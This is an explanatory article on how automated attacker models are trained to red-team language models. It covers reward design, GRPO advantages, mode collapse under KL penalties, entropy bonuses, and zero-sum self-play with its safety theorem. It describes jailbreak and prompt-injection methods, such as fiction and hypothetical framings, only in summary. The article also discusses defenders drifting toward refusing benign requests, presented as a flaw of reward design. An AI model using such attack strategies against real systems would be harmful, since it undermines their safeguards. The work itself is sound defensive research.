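# What objective an automated attacker model should be trained to pursue

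## What is an automated attacker and what is it for?

An automated attacker is a model, nearly always a language model, that developers train to make another model fail. It automates part of red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before a malicious attacker does. People still do much of this work by hand, but they are slow and expensive, and a chatbot or an AI agent (a model that uses tools such as a browser or an email account) accepts far more possible inputs than any team could try. A trained attacker can write hundreds of thousands of attacks. Whether those attacks are useful depends on the attacker's objective, the quantity it is trained to maximise.

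### The loop

Training involves three components: the attacker, the defender (the model under attack) and the judge, which decides whether an attack succeeded. One pass goes like this:

1. The attacker receives an intent, the harmful goal that the attack should achieve, such as making an email assistant forward private messages to a stranger.
2. The attacker writes an attack. This may be a message to the defender, or a passage for a web page or file that the defender will read.
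3. The defender answers or, if it is an agent, acts.
4. The judge scores the result. It may be a trained classifier, a language model with a marking scheme, or an ordinary program that checks whether the messages went out.
5. A training algorithm uses the score to adjust the attacker, so that attacks like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) writes the loop as R(M(A(g))). The attacker A turns a goal g into a prompt, the defender M responds to the prompt, and the reward function R scores the response. Training looks for the attacker with the highest average score across the goals. A developer usually has little choice about M but can define R in many ways.

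More elaborate attackers take extra steps within one pass. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker built at OpenAI that can try drafts on the defender, read the results and revise. Only the final version earns reward, and an attack that breaks the rules of the scenario scores zero whatever its effect on the defender.

The attacks fall into two broad classes. A jailbreak gets a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. A prompt injection gets a model to follow instructions from a source with no authority to give them, typically text that an outsider planted in a web page, email or file.

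The difference between jailbreaks and injections affects how the judge scores an attack. A model can comply with a jailbreak to different degrees, so Wallace and colleagues reward the attacker according to how close the answer comes to a maximally harmful one. Injections tend to be all or nothing. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) points out that the agent must make one specific tool call with the right details, and that a generally compliant model may still send the money to the wrong account. The score is then 1 or 0, and early in training it is nearly always 0.

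### Where trained attackers came from

The loop dates from 2022, when Perez, Huang and colleagues published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They looked for questions that would draw offensive replies from a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. They first had Gopher itself write half a million questions, with no training for the task. A smaller model, acting as judge, classified 18,444 of the replies (about 3.7%) as offensive. The researchers then fine-tuned the question writer on questions that had worked and trained it further with reinforcement learning, using a reward that rose with the judge's estimate of how likely the reply was to be offensive. In the most aggressive setting, more than 40% of the questions succeeded, but they were heavily repetitive, a problem now called mode collapse.

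The structure of the loop is still recognisably the one from 2022, but both sides have grown much stronger since. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red roughly as much computation as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for one of its production models. On scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming competition, GPT-Red found working injections in more cases than the human contestants had.

### How a score changes the attacker

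Reinforcement learning suits this problem because it needs only a way to score outputs, whereas supervised training needs examples of the right output, and nobody has a list of attacks that will work on a new defender. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so repeated sampling yields different attacks for the same intent. The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in attacks that scored higher than expected and lowers it for tokens in attacks that scored lower. The difference between an attack's score and the expected score is called the advantage.

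Expected by what standard? An older method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trains a second model, often as large as the first, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), to train a model on mathematics problems. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares each with the rest:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

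Here r is the reward of one output and A is its advantage. Suppose the attacker writes 16 attacks for one intent, of which 4 succeed and score 1 while 12 fail and score 0. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The 16 advantages sum to zero, since 4 × 1.73 ≈ 12 × 0.58.

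Each successful attack counts for more when successes are rarer. If only 1 attack in 16 works, its advantage is about +3.87 and each failure's is −0.26. This boost comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which not everyone thinks is wise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the division favours prompts on which results hardly vary, but that without it the algorithm gives less weight to prompts with a few successes among many failures, which may be the ones worth learning from.

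When all 16 attacks on an intent fail, or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the advantage formula gives zero divided by zero. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets the advantage to zero in such cases. Apart from any separate penalty terms, the attacker therefore learns only from intents on which some attacks succeed and others fail.

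This is a serious obstacle against a well-defended model. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) used standard GRPO to train an attacker against Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model that its makers had tuned to resist injections. Across 13 benchmarks, the attacker succeeded on 5% of single attempts. Adding a bonus for continued exploration and extra weight for rare successes raised this to 87%. Chen and colleagues instead had a second language model compare each new attack with the best one so far and estimate which was more likely to work, so that two failures could receive different scores. This lets the attacker learn from failed attacks, but it also changes the objective, because the attacker is now partly rewarded for attacks that another model estimates are promising.

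GRPO, in any version, compares numbers. Four successes in identical words receive the same +1.73 as four successes that have nothing in common.

Most attackers also train under a KL penalty, which lowers the objective as the attacker's next-token probabilities move further from those of a frozen reference model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The reference model is usually the attacker as it was before reinforcement learning. A heavy penalty keeps the attacks fluent and close to what the original model would have written, while a lighter one lets the attacker change more to increase its reward. Perez and colleagues tried three strengths and got their rate of more than 40% with the lightest.

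### Counting successes

Researchers usually measure an attacker by its attack success rate (ASR). ASR@k is the share of goals for which at least one of k attacks succeeds. ASR@1 is the rate for a single attack, which researchers often average over several attacks to reduce noise.

Two attackers that each make ten attacks on each of four goals can have the same ASR@1 but different ASR@10s. If one succeeds with 10, 1, 1 and 0 attacks on the four goals, its ASR@1 is 12 out of 40, or 30%, and its ASR@10 is 3 out of 4, or 75%. If the other succeeds with 6, 6, 0 and 0, its ASR@1 is also 30%, but its ASR@10 is 50%. The gap between the two measures can be wide in practice. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks for agents, Yin and colleagues' attacker reached an ASR@1 of 24% and an ASR@10 of 38% against OpenAI's GPT-5-nano.

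Almost any attack looks strong if it gets enough attempts. If one attempt works with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack that works one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. They took the number 392 from a published comparison that scored one method on the best of 392 responses and its rival on a single response, then reported success rates of 89% and 31%. They also sent plain harmful requests, with no attack, to Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023. With 50 tries per request and very random sampling, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

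The judge is another source of error. In an example from the same paper, two defenders each fail on exactly half the attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But on one defender the judge misses more successful attacks than it wrongly counts, and on the other it does the reverse, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Training an attacker on such a judge's scores makes the judge's mistakes part of the attacker's objective.

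### Three uses for an attacker

Developers want attackers for at least three things, and they often want all three from the same model.

One use of an automated attacker is to measure the worst a defender will do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, argues that defences shouldn't be evaluated against a fixed list of attacks, because real adversaries adapt to the defence. Yin and colleagues' results support this. Hand-written attack templates succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-8B on 4% to 7% of attempts, while their trained attacker succeeded on 87%. But even a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on how vulnerable a defender is. When Yin and colleagues retrained their attacker on a broader set of tasks, its ASR@10 on AgentDojo rose from 38% to 75% against the same defender, GPT-5-nano.

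Another use is to find out what kinds of failure a defender has, rather than how often it fails. Chouldechova and colleagues note that much red teaming serves as an "existence proof" because it turns up examples of bad behaviour that nobody had thought to look for. These examples matter because different failures need different repairs, and a developer can repair only the kinds they know about. Perez and colleagues listed four repairs: blocking phrases that recur in harmful outputs, removing offensive training data that the model quotes, adding an example of good behaviour to the model's instructions, and training the model away from the harmful reply. No single attacker, human or automated, searches everywhere. In an earlier dataset, 36% of the questions written by paid human adversaries were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from Perez and colleagues' trained attackers.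 Perez and colleagues concluded that the two approaches were complementary.

The last use is to produce attacks for training the defender. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), describes the system's aim as finding vulnerabilities so that the company can fix them before wider deployment. OpenAI included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6, and in a later exercise on scenarios outside that training, GPT-Red succeeded on fewer than 4% of attempts against the new model. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 competition, which may be a better sign of general robustness because those attacks didn't come from the attacker used in its training.

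These purposes require different attacks, so a stronger attacker is not necessarily better for all of them. Measuring the worst case takes only one very strong attack per goal, and the attacker can use the same strategy (the technique, as distinct from the intent) every time. That attacker is nearly useless for mapping failures, which requires an example of each kind of failure, including kinds that attacks trigger only one time in twenty. An attacker trained to maximize its success rate would tend to drop those attacks.

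Training data also needs variety and the right difficulty. If GRPO also trains the defender, then by the arithmetic above, an attack that always works or never works doesn't change the defender, just as it doesn't change the attacker. OpenAI sorted one set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. Adding more attacks doesn't make up for a lack of variety. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reported a case in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a larger set may conceal many repeats of a single attack.

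Researchers have proposed several kinds of objective. The simplest rewards only success, as in Yin and colleagues' score of 1 or 0. Another is a zero-sum game, in which the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite Self-RedTeam, a 2025 system in which a single model learns both roles this way.

A non-zero-sum game gives each side its own reward. In many of GPT-Red's scenarios, the attacker earns reward when a valid attack succeeds, and the defender earns reward when it resists the attack and finishes the user's task. If the defender ignores the injected instruction but fails to finish the task, neither side earns reward.

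Diversity-rewarded objectives, such as the one Beutel and colleagues used, add a reward term for attacks that differ from earlier ones. The remaining family of objectives trains the attacker to sample attacks in proportion to their reward rather than to maximise reward, so an attack with half the reward of another is sampled half as often.

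## Why does an attacker rewarded only for success repeat itself?

An attacker rewarded only for success repeats itself because repetition earns the most reward. If one attack on an intent works more often than all the others, every use of a different attack lowers the average score. This repetition, called mode collapse, can therefore happen even in a training run with no bugs, a perfect judge and ample exploration. How far it goes depends on the KL penalty and how long training lasts.

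### The best attack takes all the probability

Take a single intent. Let π(a) be the probability that the attacker writes attack a, and s(a) the probability that a succeeds. The attacker's expected success is

J(π) = Σ π(a) s(a)

J is an average of the attacks' success rates, weighted by how often the attacker uses each attack, so it can't exceed the success rate of the best attack. If there is one best attack, the attacker reaches that maximum only by using it every time. If several attacks tie for best, any split among them gives the same J, so the objective doesn't reward using more than one.

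*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and distinguishes it from the more familiar problems of poor exploration and a flawed reward. Even if an attacker had tried every possible text and its reward were flawless, it would still settle on the text with the highest reward.

Suppose an untrained attacker uses three families of attack, each built on a different strategy. The first family makes up 90% of its attempts and succeeds 10% of the time, the second makes up 9% and succeeds 50% of the time, and the third makes up 1% and succeeds 90% of the time. Overall, the attacker succeeds 14.4% of the time. If it is rewarded only for success, its best policy is to always use the third family, which raises its success rate to 90%. It then never uses the second family, although half of those attacks work.

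### What a KL penalty changes

Since most attackers train under a KL penalty, the usual objective, as *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) gives it, is expected success minus that penalty:

J(π) = Σ π(a) s(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π₀(a))

Here π₀ is the reference model and β is the weight of the penalty. To find the best π, add a multiplier λ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, differentiate with respect to each π(a) and set the result to zero:

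s(a) − β (log(π(a) / π₀(a)) + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives log π(a) = log π₀(a) + s(a)/β + a constant, and therefore

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(s(a)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective is concave, so this is its maximum. Korbak and colleagues derived the formula for language models in general, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short proof followed here. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A small β makes the evidence count for more.

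For the three families at β = 0.1, the weights are 0.90 × e¹ ≈ 2.4, 0.09 × e⁵ ≈ 13.4 and 0.01 × e⁹ ≈ 81.0. Dividing each by their total, Z ≈ 96.8, gives the shares in the fifth column.

| Family | Success rate | Untrained share | Share at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 0.1 | Share at β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 90% | 78% | 3% | almost 0 |
| Second | 50% | 9% | 17% | 14% | almost 0 |
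| Third | 90% | 1% | 4% | 84% | almost 100% |
| Average success | | 14% | 20% | 82% | 90% |

The attacker is not varied in any column of this table. It mostly repeats the reference model's usual attacks, which rarely work, when the penalty is heavy, and mostly repeats the best attack when the penalty is light. The penalty preserves the reference model's distribution, even if that distribution is narrow.

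Dividing the formula for one attack by the formula for another shows what the penalty does protect:

π*(a) / π*(b) = (π₀(a) / π₀(b)) × exp((s(a) − s(b)) / β)

Two attacks that work equally often keep the ratio they had in the reference model, so the attacker can keep using both. But when β is small, even a modest difference in success rate can outweigh that ratio. If one attack works ten percentage points more often than another, the difference multiplies its share relative to the other by about 1.2 at β = 0.5 and by e²⁰, or about 485 million, at β = 0.005.

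With GRPO, the penalty is weaker than its nominal weight suggests. GRPO's advantage formula divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is at most 0.5 when rewards are 0 or 1. This at least doubles every difference in reward but leaves the penalty unchanged.

### Early attackers

Results from Perez and colleagues in 2022 already showed a tradeoff between success and variety across the three KL penalty strengths they tried. They weighted the penalty by α and the reinforcement learning loss by 1 − α. They measured variety in several ways, including Self-BLEU, which is higher when questions share more wording, and the percentage of three-word sequences that were unique.

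| Question writer | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Fine-tuned on successful questions | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.40 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.30 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |

At α = 0.40, reinforcement learning raised success and barely reduced variety compared with the fine-tuned model it started from. At α = 0.30, success tripled again, but 78% of the questions contained the same word, because the attacker had settled on variations of one hypothetical question. The penalty weight α/(1 − α), which acts as β, fell only from 0.67 to 0.43, but β appears inside an exponential, so a small change can have a large effect. The reward that Perez and colleagues used, −log(1 − r), made this worse. Here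 r is the judge's estimate of the probability that the reply was offensive, so a reply with r = 0.99 earned about 4.6, while one with r = 0.5 earned about 0.7.

A year later, *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) reported that without the usual reward term for variety, its attacker collapsed onto a very narrow set of prompts against both GPT-2-xl and a version of GPT-3. One sampled attack on GPT-2-xl consisted of two words repeated in changing order.

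### Which attack wins

The formula for π* gives the end point of training, but developers usually stop long before it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out what happens on the way. They consider a simplified learner that chooses directly among a fixed set of outcomes and follows the exact gradient of expected reward, with no penalty. If p is the current probability of an outcome and A its advantage (without GRPO's division), then for any two outcomes i and j

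d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ

The advantage of each attack is multiplied by that attack's probability, because the attacker learns about an attack only when it writes it. Common attacks therefore gain probability faster than rare ones of the same quality, and they gain it even faster as they become more common.

In the three-family example, average success starts at 0.144. The second family has an advantage of 0.356 and a share of 0.09, which multiply to 0.032. The third has an advantage of 0.756 but a share of 0.01, for a product of 0.0076. So the second family at first pulls further ahead of the third, even though the third works nearly twice as often. The third would eventually overtake it with exact gradients, but a real attacker learns from samples. If it writes 16 attacks per intent, about 85% of the groups will contain no attack from the third family (0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85). A developer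 who stops training early may therefore have an attacker that has collapsed onto a mediocre attack because that attack was common at the start.

The same equation explains why, when two attacks work equally well, the more common one increases its lead as long as some worse attacks remain in the mix. Sinha and colleagues illustrate this with a grid on which four symmetrical regions carry the same high reward. GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for randomness.

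Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable under expected reward and that a KL penalty only pushes against it. The claim of inevitability is a theorem about their simplified learner. The theorem leaves out that a language model adjusts the same parameters for every attack it writes, so raising one attack's probability also raises the probability of similar ones. The claim about the KL penalty is consistent with the formula for π*, in which a large enough β stops the collapse but reduces the attacker's success.

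### Measuring the narrowing

The most detailed measurements come from two November 2026 papers by Chris Tava at Microsoft. In one, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 attacker against Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. In each of 12 rounds, Tava updated the attacker twice and then the defender once. Before each attacker update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 intents. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with a KL weight of 0.005.

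After every attacker update, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 intents not used in training. A separate model converted each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. Tava then divided the average distance between attacks on the same intent by the same average for the untrained attacker. A value of 0.75 means the attacks are a quarter less spread out than the untrained attacker's.

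By the end of training, the three runs had kept 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of their spread. Meanwhile, the share of intents on which the first attack succeeded against the original defender rose from 4%, 0% and 0% to 85%, 58% and 77%. In two of the runs, the spread rose before it fell, reaching 1.41 after the first update in one and 1.66 after the second update in the other.

The kind of attack that succeeded also changed during training. Tava used the embeddings to sort successful attacks automatically into seven families. In the first three rollouts (batches of attacks, one before each update), 53% of successes asked for the harmful content in another format and 14% wrapped the request in a fiction or hypothetical. In the last three, 16% asked for another format and 63% used a fiction or hypothetical. This shift varied between runs. One run ended with 79% of its successes in the hypothetical family,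 while another had no family above 32%, even though it had lost just as much spread. An attacker can evidently keep using several families while its attacks within each become more alike.

These figures describe a partial collapse, much milder than the one in 2022. At the last checkpoint, only 13% to 21% of pairs of attacks on the same intent were near-duplicates. Some of the decline in spread comes from attacks growing longer during training, since longer texts tend to have closer embeddings even without training. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the runs had kept 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72 of their spread, with each uncertainty interval extending above 0.75. Tava also chose when to stop after seeing intermediate results, which can make the final numbers look stronger than they are. We can be fairly confident that the attackers narrowed, because even the length-matched intervals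 lie below 1, but less confident about how much.

Success rates gave no hint of any of this. By the end, every run had an ASR@8 of 100%.

### Six candidate causes

An attacker that trains against a changing defender could narrow for reasons unrelated to its own reward. In the second paper, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, considers six candidates:

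- **Defender adaptation:** the defender learns to refuse most attacks, leaving fewer that work.
- **A success edge:** some kinds of attack work better than others against this defender and judge, regardless of training.
- **Reward reinforcement:** the updates make successful attacks more common, which produces more successes of the same kind.
- **Row selection:** each update uses at most 512 attacks, and the selection might favour some kinds.
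- **Update size:** a few very large updates push the attacker into a corner.
- **Measurement:** the embedding distances fall for some other reason, such as length.

Tava ran the training three times from the same random seed, once unchanged, once with the defender frozen, and once with the attacker's learning rate halved.

| Run | Spread kept at iteration 12 | Spread kept at iteration 24 | First iteration below 0.75 | Attacks that succeed at iteration 24 |
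|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained defender | 0.891 | 0.552 | 16 | 84% |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 10 | 67% |
| Half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 19 | 53% |

The attacker narrowed sooner when the defender was frozen, so the defender's adaptation does not explain the narrowing. By iteration 24, the difference between the frozen and co-trained runs was within the margin of error. Updating the defender seems to delay the collapse, perhaps because it keeps changing which attacks work best, but it did not prevent the collapse here. However, this defender was not very demanding. Each of its updates took about 12 optimisation steps, and Tava leaves open what a stronger defender would do.

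The size of the delay is also uncertain. The frozen and co-trained runs had identical settings for the first two iterations, before the defender's first update, yet they had already diverged by then (1.074 of the spread against 0.915). The frozen run had also made two very large early updates, which may have made it lose spread sooner. However, the four co-trained runs across both papers still had between 0.70 and 0.89 of their spread at iteration 12, well above the frozen run's 0.496.

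Halving the learning rate delayed the narrowing further, partly because progress was slower. When Tava compared the runs at similar levels of success instead of at the same iteration, the half-rate run fell between the other two. It lost about 30% of its spread without ever making a very large update, which is evidence against update size as the main cause. Row selection made no visible difference, because the selected attacks were as varied as the full set. Length again explained some, but not all, of the decline.

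That leaves the success edge and reward reinforcement. There is direct evidence for the edge. Tava compared each new attack with its nearest neighbour among the previous iteration's attacks on the same intent. Over iterations 2 to 12, attacks whose neighbour had succeeded were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than the rest. The gap was about the same in all three runs and didn't shrink after a defender update. In all 72 updates of the earlier three runs, successful attacks were also closer to one another than attacks in general were, so an update that favours successes favours a narrower set of attacks from the start.

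Late in the co-trained run, for example, 83–88% of training attacks began with the same four words, up from 7–16% earlier. Attacks with that opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. The attacker was abandoning attacks that worked more than half the time because others worked slightly better. Under the formula for π*, with a KL weight of 0.005, a ten-point gap is more than enough to eliminate the less successful attacks.

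At first, attacks that used the opening scored above average, so training made them more likely. Once nearly all the attacks used it, the average score was close to theirs, so their advantage was close to zero and the remaining alternatives had negative advantages. From then on, training mainly made the alternatives rarer.

Tava's evidence for reinforcement is less direct. The paper doesn't measure whether an update raises the probability of a particular successful attack, and in the three earlier runs, the families that did best in one iteration were hardly more common in the next. An attacker may also get better at a kind of attack by writing it often, in which case the favoured attacks succeed more partly because of the narrowing. With only one judge, nobody can tell whether those attacks exploit a weakness in the defender or a quirk of the judge. All the distances come from one embedding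 model, and a count of shared three-word sequences showed no comparable decline. The attacks had become more alike in their openings and meaning, but most of their exact wording still varied.

At iteration 8, the co-trained attacker found a working attack within eight tries for 92% of the intents, and its spread was still slightly above that of the untrained model. An attacker can therefore become successful before it loses variety, so earlier checkpoints may be worth keeping.

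### Why adding randomness doesn't restore variety

A natural remedy is to reward the attacker for being less predictable, usually measured by entropy. Entropy is high when the attacker spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this after their method, AdvGRPO, collapsed onto a few framings. Their attacker had a KL weight of 0.1, twenty times Tava's, and its reward included scores for the quality of the attack as well as its success.

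They trained three attackers for 200 steps against a fixed GPT-4.1. The first had no remedy for repetition. The second earned a bonus for entropy in the first five tokens, where an attack's strategy tends to show, but only when average entropy fell below a threshold. The third used OPEFO (on-policy entropy-flow optimisation), which sorts tokens by whether an update would raise or lower entropy and rescales their contributions so that the two effects balance. Each attacker then wrote eight attacks per intent.

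| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy at the end | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

OPEFO changed very little. The bonus made the attacks somewhat more varied but lowered the success rate by ten points, and it was hard to tune. When Bullwinkel and colleagues raised its maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.15, entropy exploded and the attacks became incoherent. In the samples they read, nearly all the attacks produced without a remedy or with OPEFO presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. With the bonus, some involved a documentary, a screenplay or a training course instead, which they regard as the same strategy.

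An entropy bonus doesn't solve this problem because entropy doesn't distinguish a new strategy from a new wording. The total entropy of an attacker's output is the entropy of its choice of strategy plus the entropy of its wording given the strategy. An attacker with one strategy and 1,000 equally likely wordings has an entropy of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. An attacker with ten strategies and ten wordings of each, all equally likely, has an entropy of ln 100, or about 4.6. The bonus would favour the first attacker, although a developer who wants to find different failures would prefer the second. Rewording is also the easier way to earn the bonus, since a paraphrase of a good attack usually still works and an unfamiliar strategy usually doesn't.

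The comparison gives no figures for the untrained attacker, so it ranks the remedies but doesn't measure how much variety training removed. Still, the attackers became less varied even though they faced a fixed defender. Tava's did too, with a different defender and a much heavier KL penalty. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that variety requires a signal that depends on strategy or meaning, such as a diversity reward.

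### A case where success and variety rose together

One recent result seems to conflict with this. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained Qwen3-8B as an attacker, again with GRPO and a reward for success, apart from a small penalty for badly formatted output. They trained against three defenders and took the best attacker from each. The best one overall succeeded on 85% of attacks on the kinds of goal it had trained on, compared with 34% for the untrained model. Among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also produced more varied successful attacks.

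The prompts probably explain this; the KL penalty's weight was only 0.001, too small to explain it. Padmakumar and colleagues used a larger model to generate many specific examples of each harmful goal and many ways of disguising a request. They combined these into 36,220 training prompts, each of which asked the attacker for one example in one disguise. The derivation of collapse applies to each prompt separately, so a completely collapsed attacker would write the same attack every time it saw a given prompt but would still write different attacks for different prompts. Tava's prompts, by contrast, specified only the intent and left the strategy to the attacker.

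The measurement also favors the more successful attackers. Padmakumar and colleagues compared successful attacks within each broad goal. When an attacker succeeds on more of its prompts, its successes come from a wider range of examples and disguises, so some of the extra distance between them may come from the specific things the attacker asks for rather than how it asks.

Even with these advantages, the best trained attackers' successful attacks were slightly less varied, on average, than the untrained model's, so training did reduce variety somewhat. The trend among the trained attackers comes from comparing a handful of models with one run each, so it doesn't show that an attacker becomes more varied as it trains. The result does suggest that a developer can supply much of the variety through the prompts and leave the attacker to find what works for each. Bullwinkel and colleagues had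 proposed something similar, training with several system prompts, but did not test it. The limitation of this approach is that the attacker will mostly explore disguises that a person or another model has already thought of.

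## What does a zero-sum game with the defender guarantee?

In theory, a zero-sum game guarantees that a defender at equilibrium answers every prompt safely, at least on average and according to the judge's ratings. It doesn't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium, or that a defender at equilibrium is useful.

As in the previous section, the attacker earns reward only for success, but the defender now trains against it for the opposite reward.

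### The theorem

The best-known example is Self-RedTeam, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. Its single model receives different instructions for each role. The attacker's policy π_A produces a prompt y_A, the defender's policy π_D produces an answer y_D, and a judge gives the pair a reward r between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise the expected reward V and the attacker tries to lower it:

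min over π_A, max over π_D, of V(π_A, π_D) = E[r(y_A, y_D)]

An unsafe answer earns −1, and a safe answer earns 0 or more. A bare refusal earns exactly 0, because it is safe but doesn't help anyone.

Theorem 1 states that if the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to any prompt has a reward of at least 0, which makes it safe. Liu and colleagues prove this by contradiction, but the argument also runs forwards:

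1. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which earns 0 against any attacker. At equilibrium no switch improves the defender's reward, so the equilibrium value V* is at least 0.
2. The attacker could switch to sending a single prompt y every time. At equilibrium no switch lowers the defender's reward, so the defender's expected reward on y is at least V*.
3. The defender's expected reward is therefore at least 0 on every prompt y, including prompts that the attacker never sends.

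The proof holds as long as the defender always has a safe fallback and the attacker can choose any prompt, regardless of how clever the attacks are or how many prompts exist.

### Safe on average, and safe according to the judge

Step 3 concerns an expected reward, and language models usually sample their answers. Suppose a prompt has a helpful, safe answer worth +1 and an unsafe answer worth −1. A defender that gives each answer half the time has an expected reward of 0, which satisfies the theorem. More generally, if the best safe answer to a prompt is worth q, the defender can be unsafe with probability up to q/(1 + q). The published proof doesn't account for this because it assumes the defender always gives the same response to a given prompt.

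The gap is limited to prompts that have a useful safe answer and that the attacker never sends at equilibrium. If the attacker does send a prompt, the defender must already be answering it as well as possible, which rules out unsafe answers because a refusal would always be better. If no safe answer to a prompt is worth more than 0, as with a plainly harmful request, then q is 0 and so is the permitted probability of an unsafe answer.

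In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) close the gap by requiring a stricter equilibrium, called subgame perfect, in which the defender must respond optimally to every possible prompt, even those the attacker would never send. The defender's answer to any prompt is then at least as good as a refusal, and therefore safe. But the defender gets no practice during training on prompts that nobody sends, and Wen and colleagues say that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models. They approximate it by alternating between training the attacker and training the defender.

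Both theorems define safety by the reward. If the judge misses some kind of harmful answer, a defender that gives such answers can still be at equilibrium. Liu and colleagues used WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier, as the judge. A defender they trained with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, did better on 8 of 11 benchmarks than the one trained with WildGuard. Self-RedTeam's defenders also improved when GPT-4o or a classifier from another benchmark did the scoring. The gains don't seem to come from quirks of WildGuard, although different classifiers can miss the same harmful answers.

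### The rewards in practice

The reward in the theorem is a simplification. In the actual training, the defender's reward has a part for harmlessness, of size H, and a part for refusing when it should and only then, of size R. WildGuard labels the attacker's prompt as harmful or benign and checks whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. The defender's reward is then:

| Defender's answer | Prompt judged harmful | Prompt judged benign |
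|---|---|---|
| Refusal | H + R | H − R |
| Harmless answer | H − R | H + R |
| Harmful answer | −H − R | −H + R |

The attacker receives the negative of each entry. Both sides also earn a small reward for following a format that separates private reasoning from the text the other side sees. The attacker earns another reward if its rewritten prompt has the same label, harmful or benign, as the seed prompt.

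These rewards match the theorem's assumptions only if H is larger than R. If the two are equal, a harmful answer to a prompt judged benign earns 0, the same as a refusal, so a reward of 0 no longer implies safety.

The format and seed rewards aren't zero-sum. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues treat them as constraints on the policies each side may use and argue that the theorem holds unchanged for the constrained game, but one of their example constraints breaks the proof as written. It forbids the defender from refusing benign prompts, which excludes the refuse-everything policy that step 1 relies on. The proof would still work with a different fallback, such as a defender that refuses all harmful prompts and answers all benign ones harmlessly. But that assumes a defender that can tell the two apart, which is most of what the training is meant to achieve.

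Benign seeds are included to keep the defender useful. If every prompt were harmful, the defender could earn the maximum, H + R, by always refusing. Liu and colleagues therefore drew 26,000 seeds, half harmful and half benign, from WildJailbreak, a public dataset containing both kinds of request. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the rest go to the defender unchanged. It disguises harmful requests as benign and makes benign ones look suspicious. On a benign request, the attacker scores higher if the defender refuses than if the defender helps.

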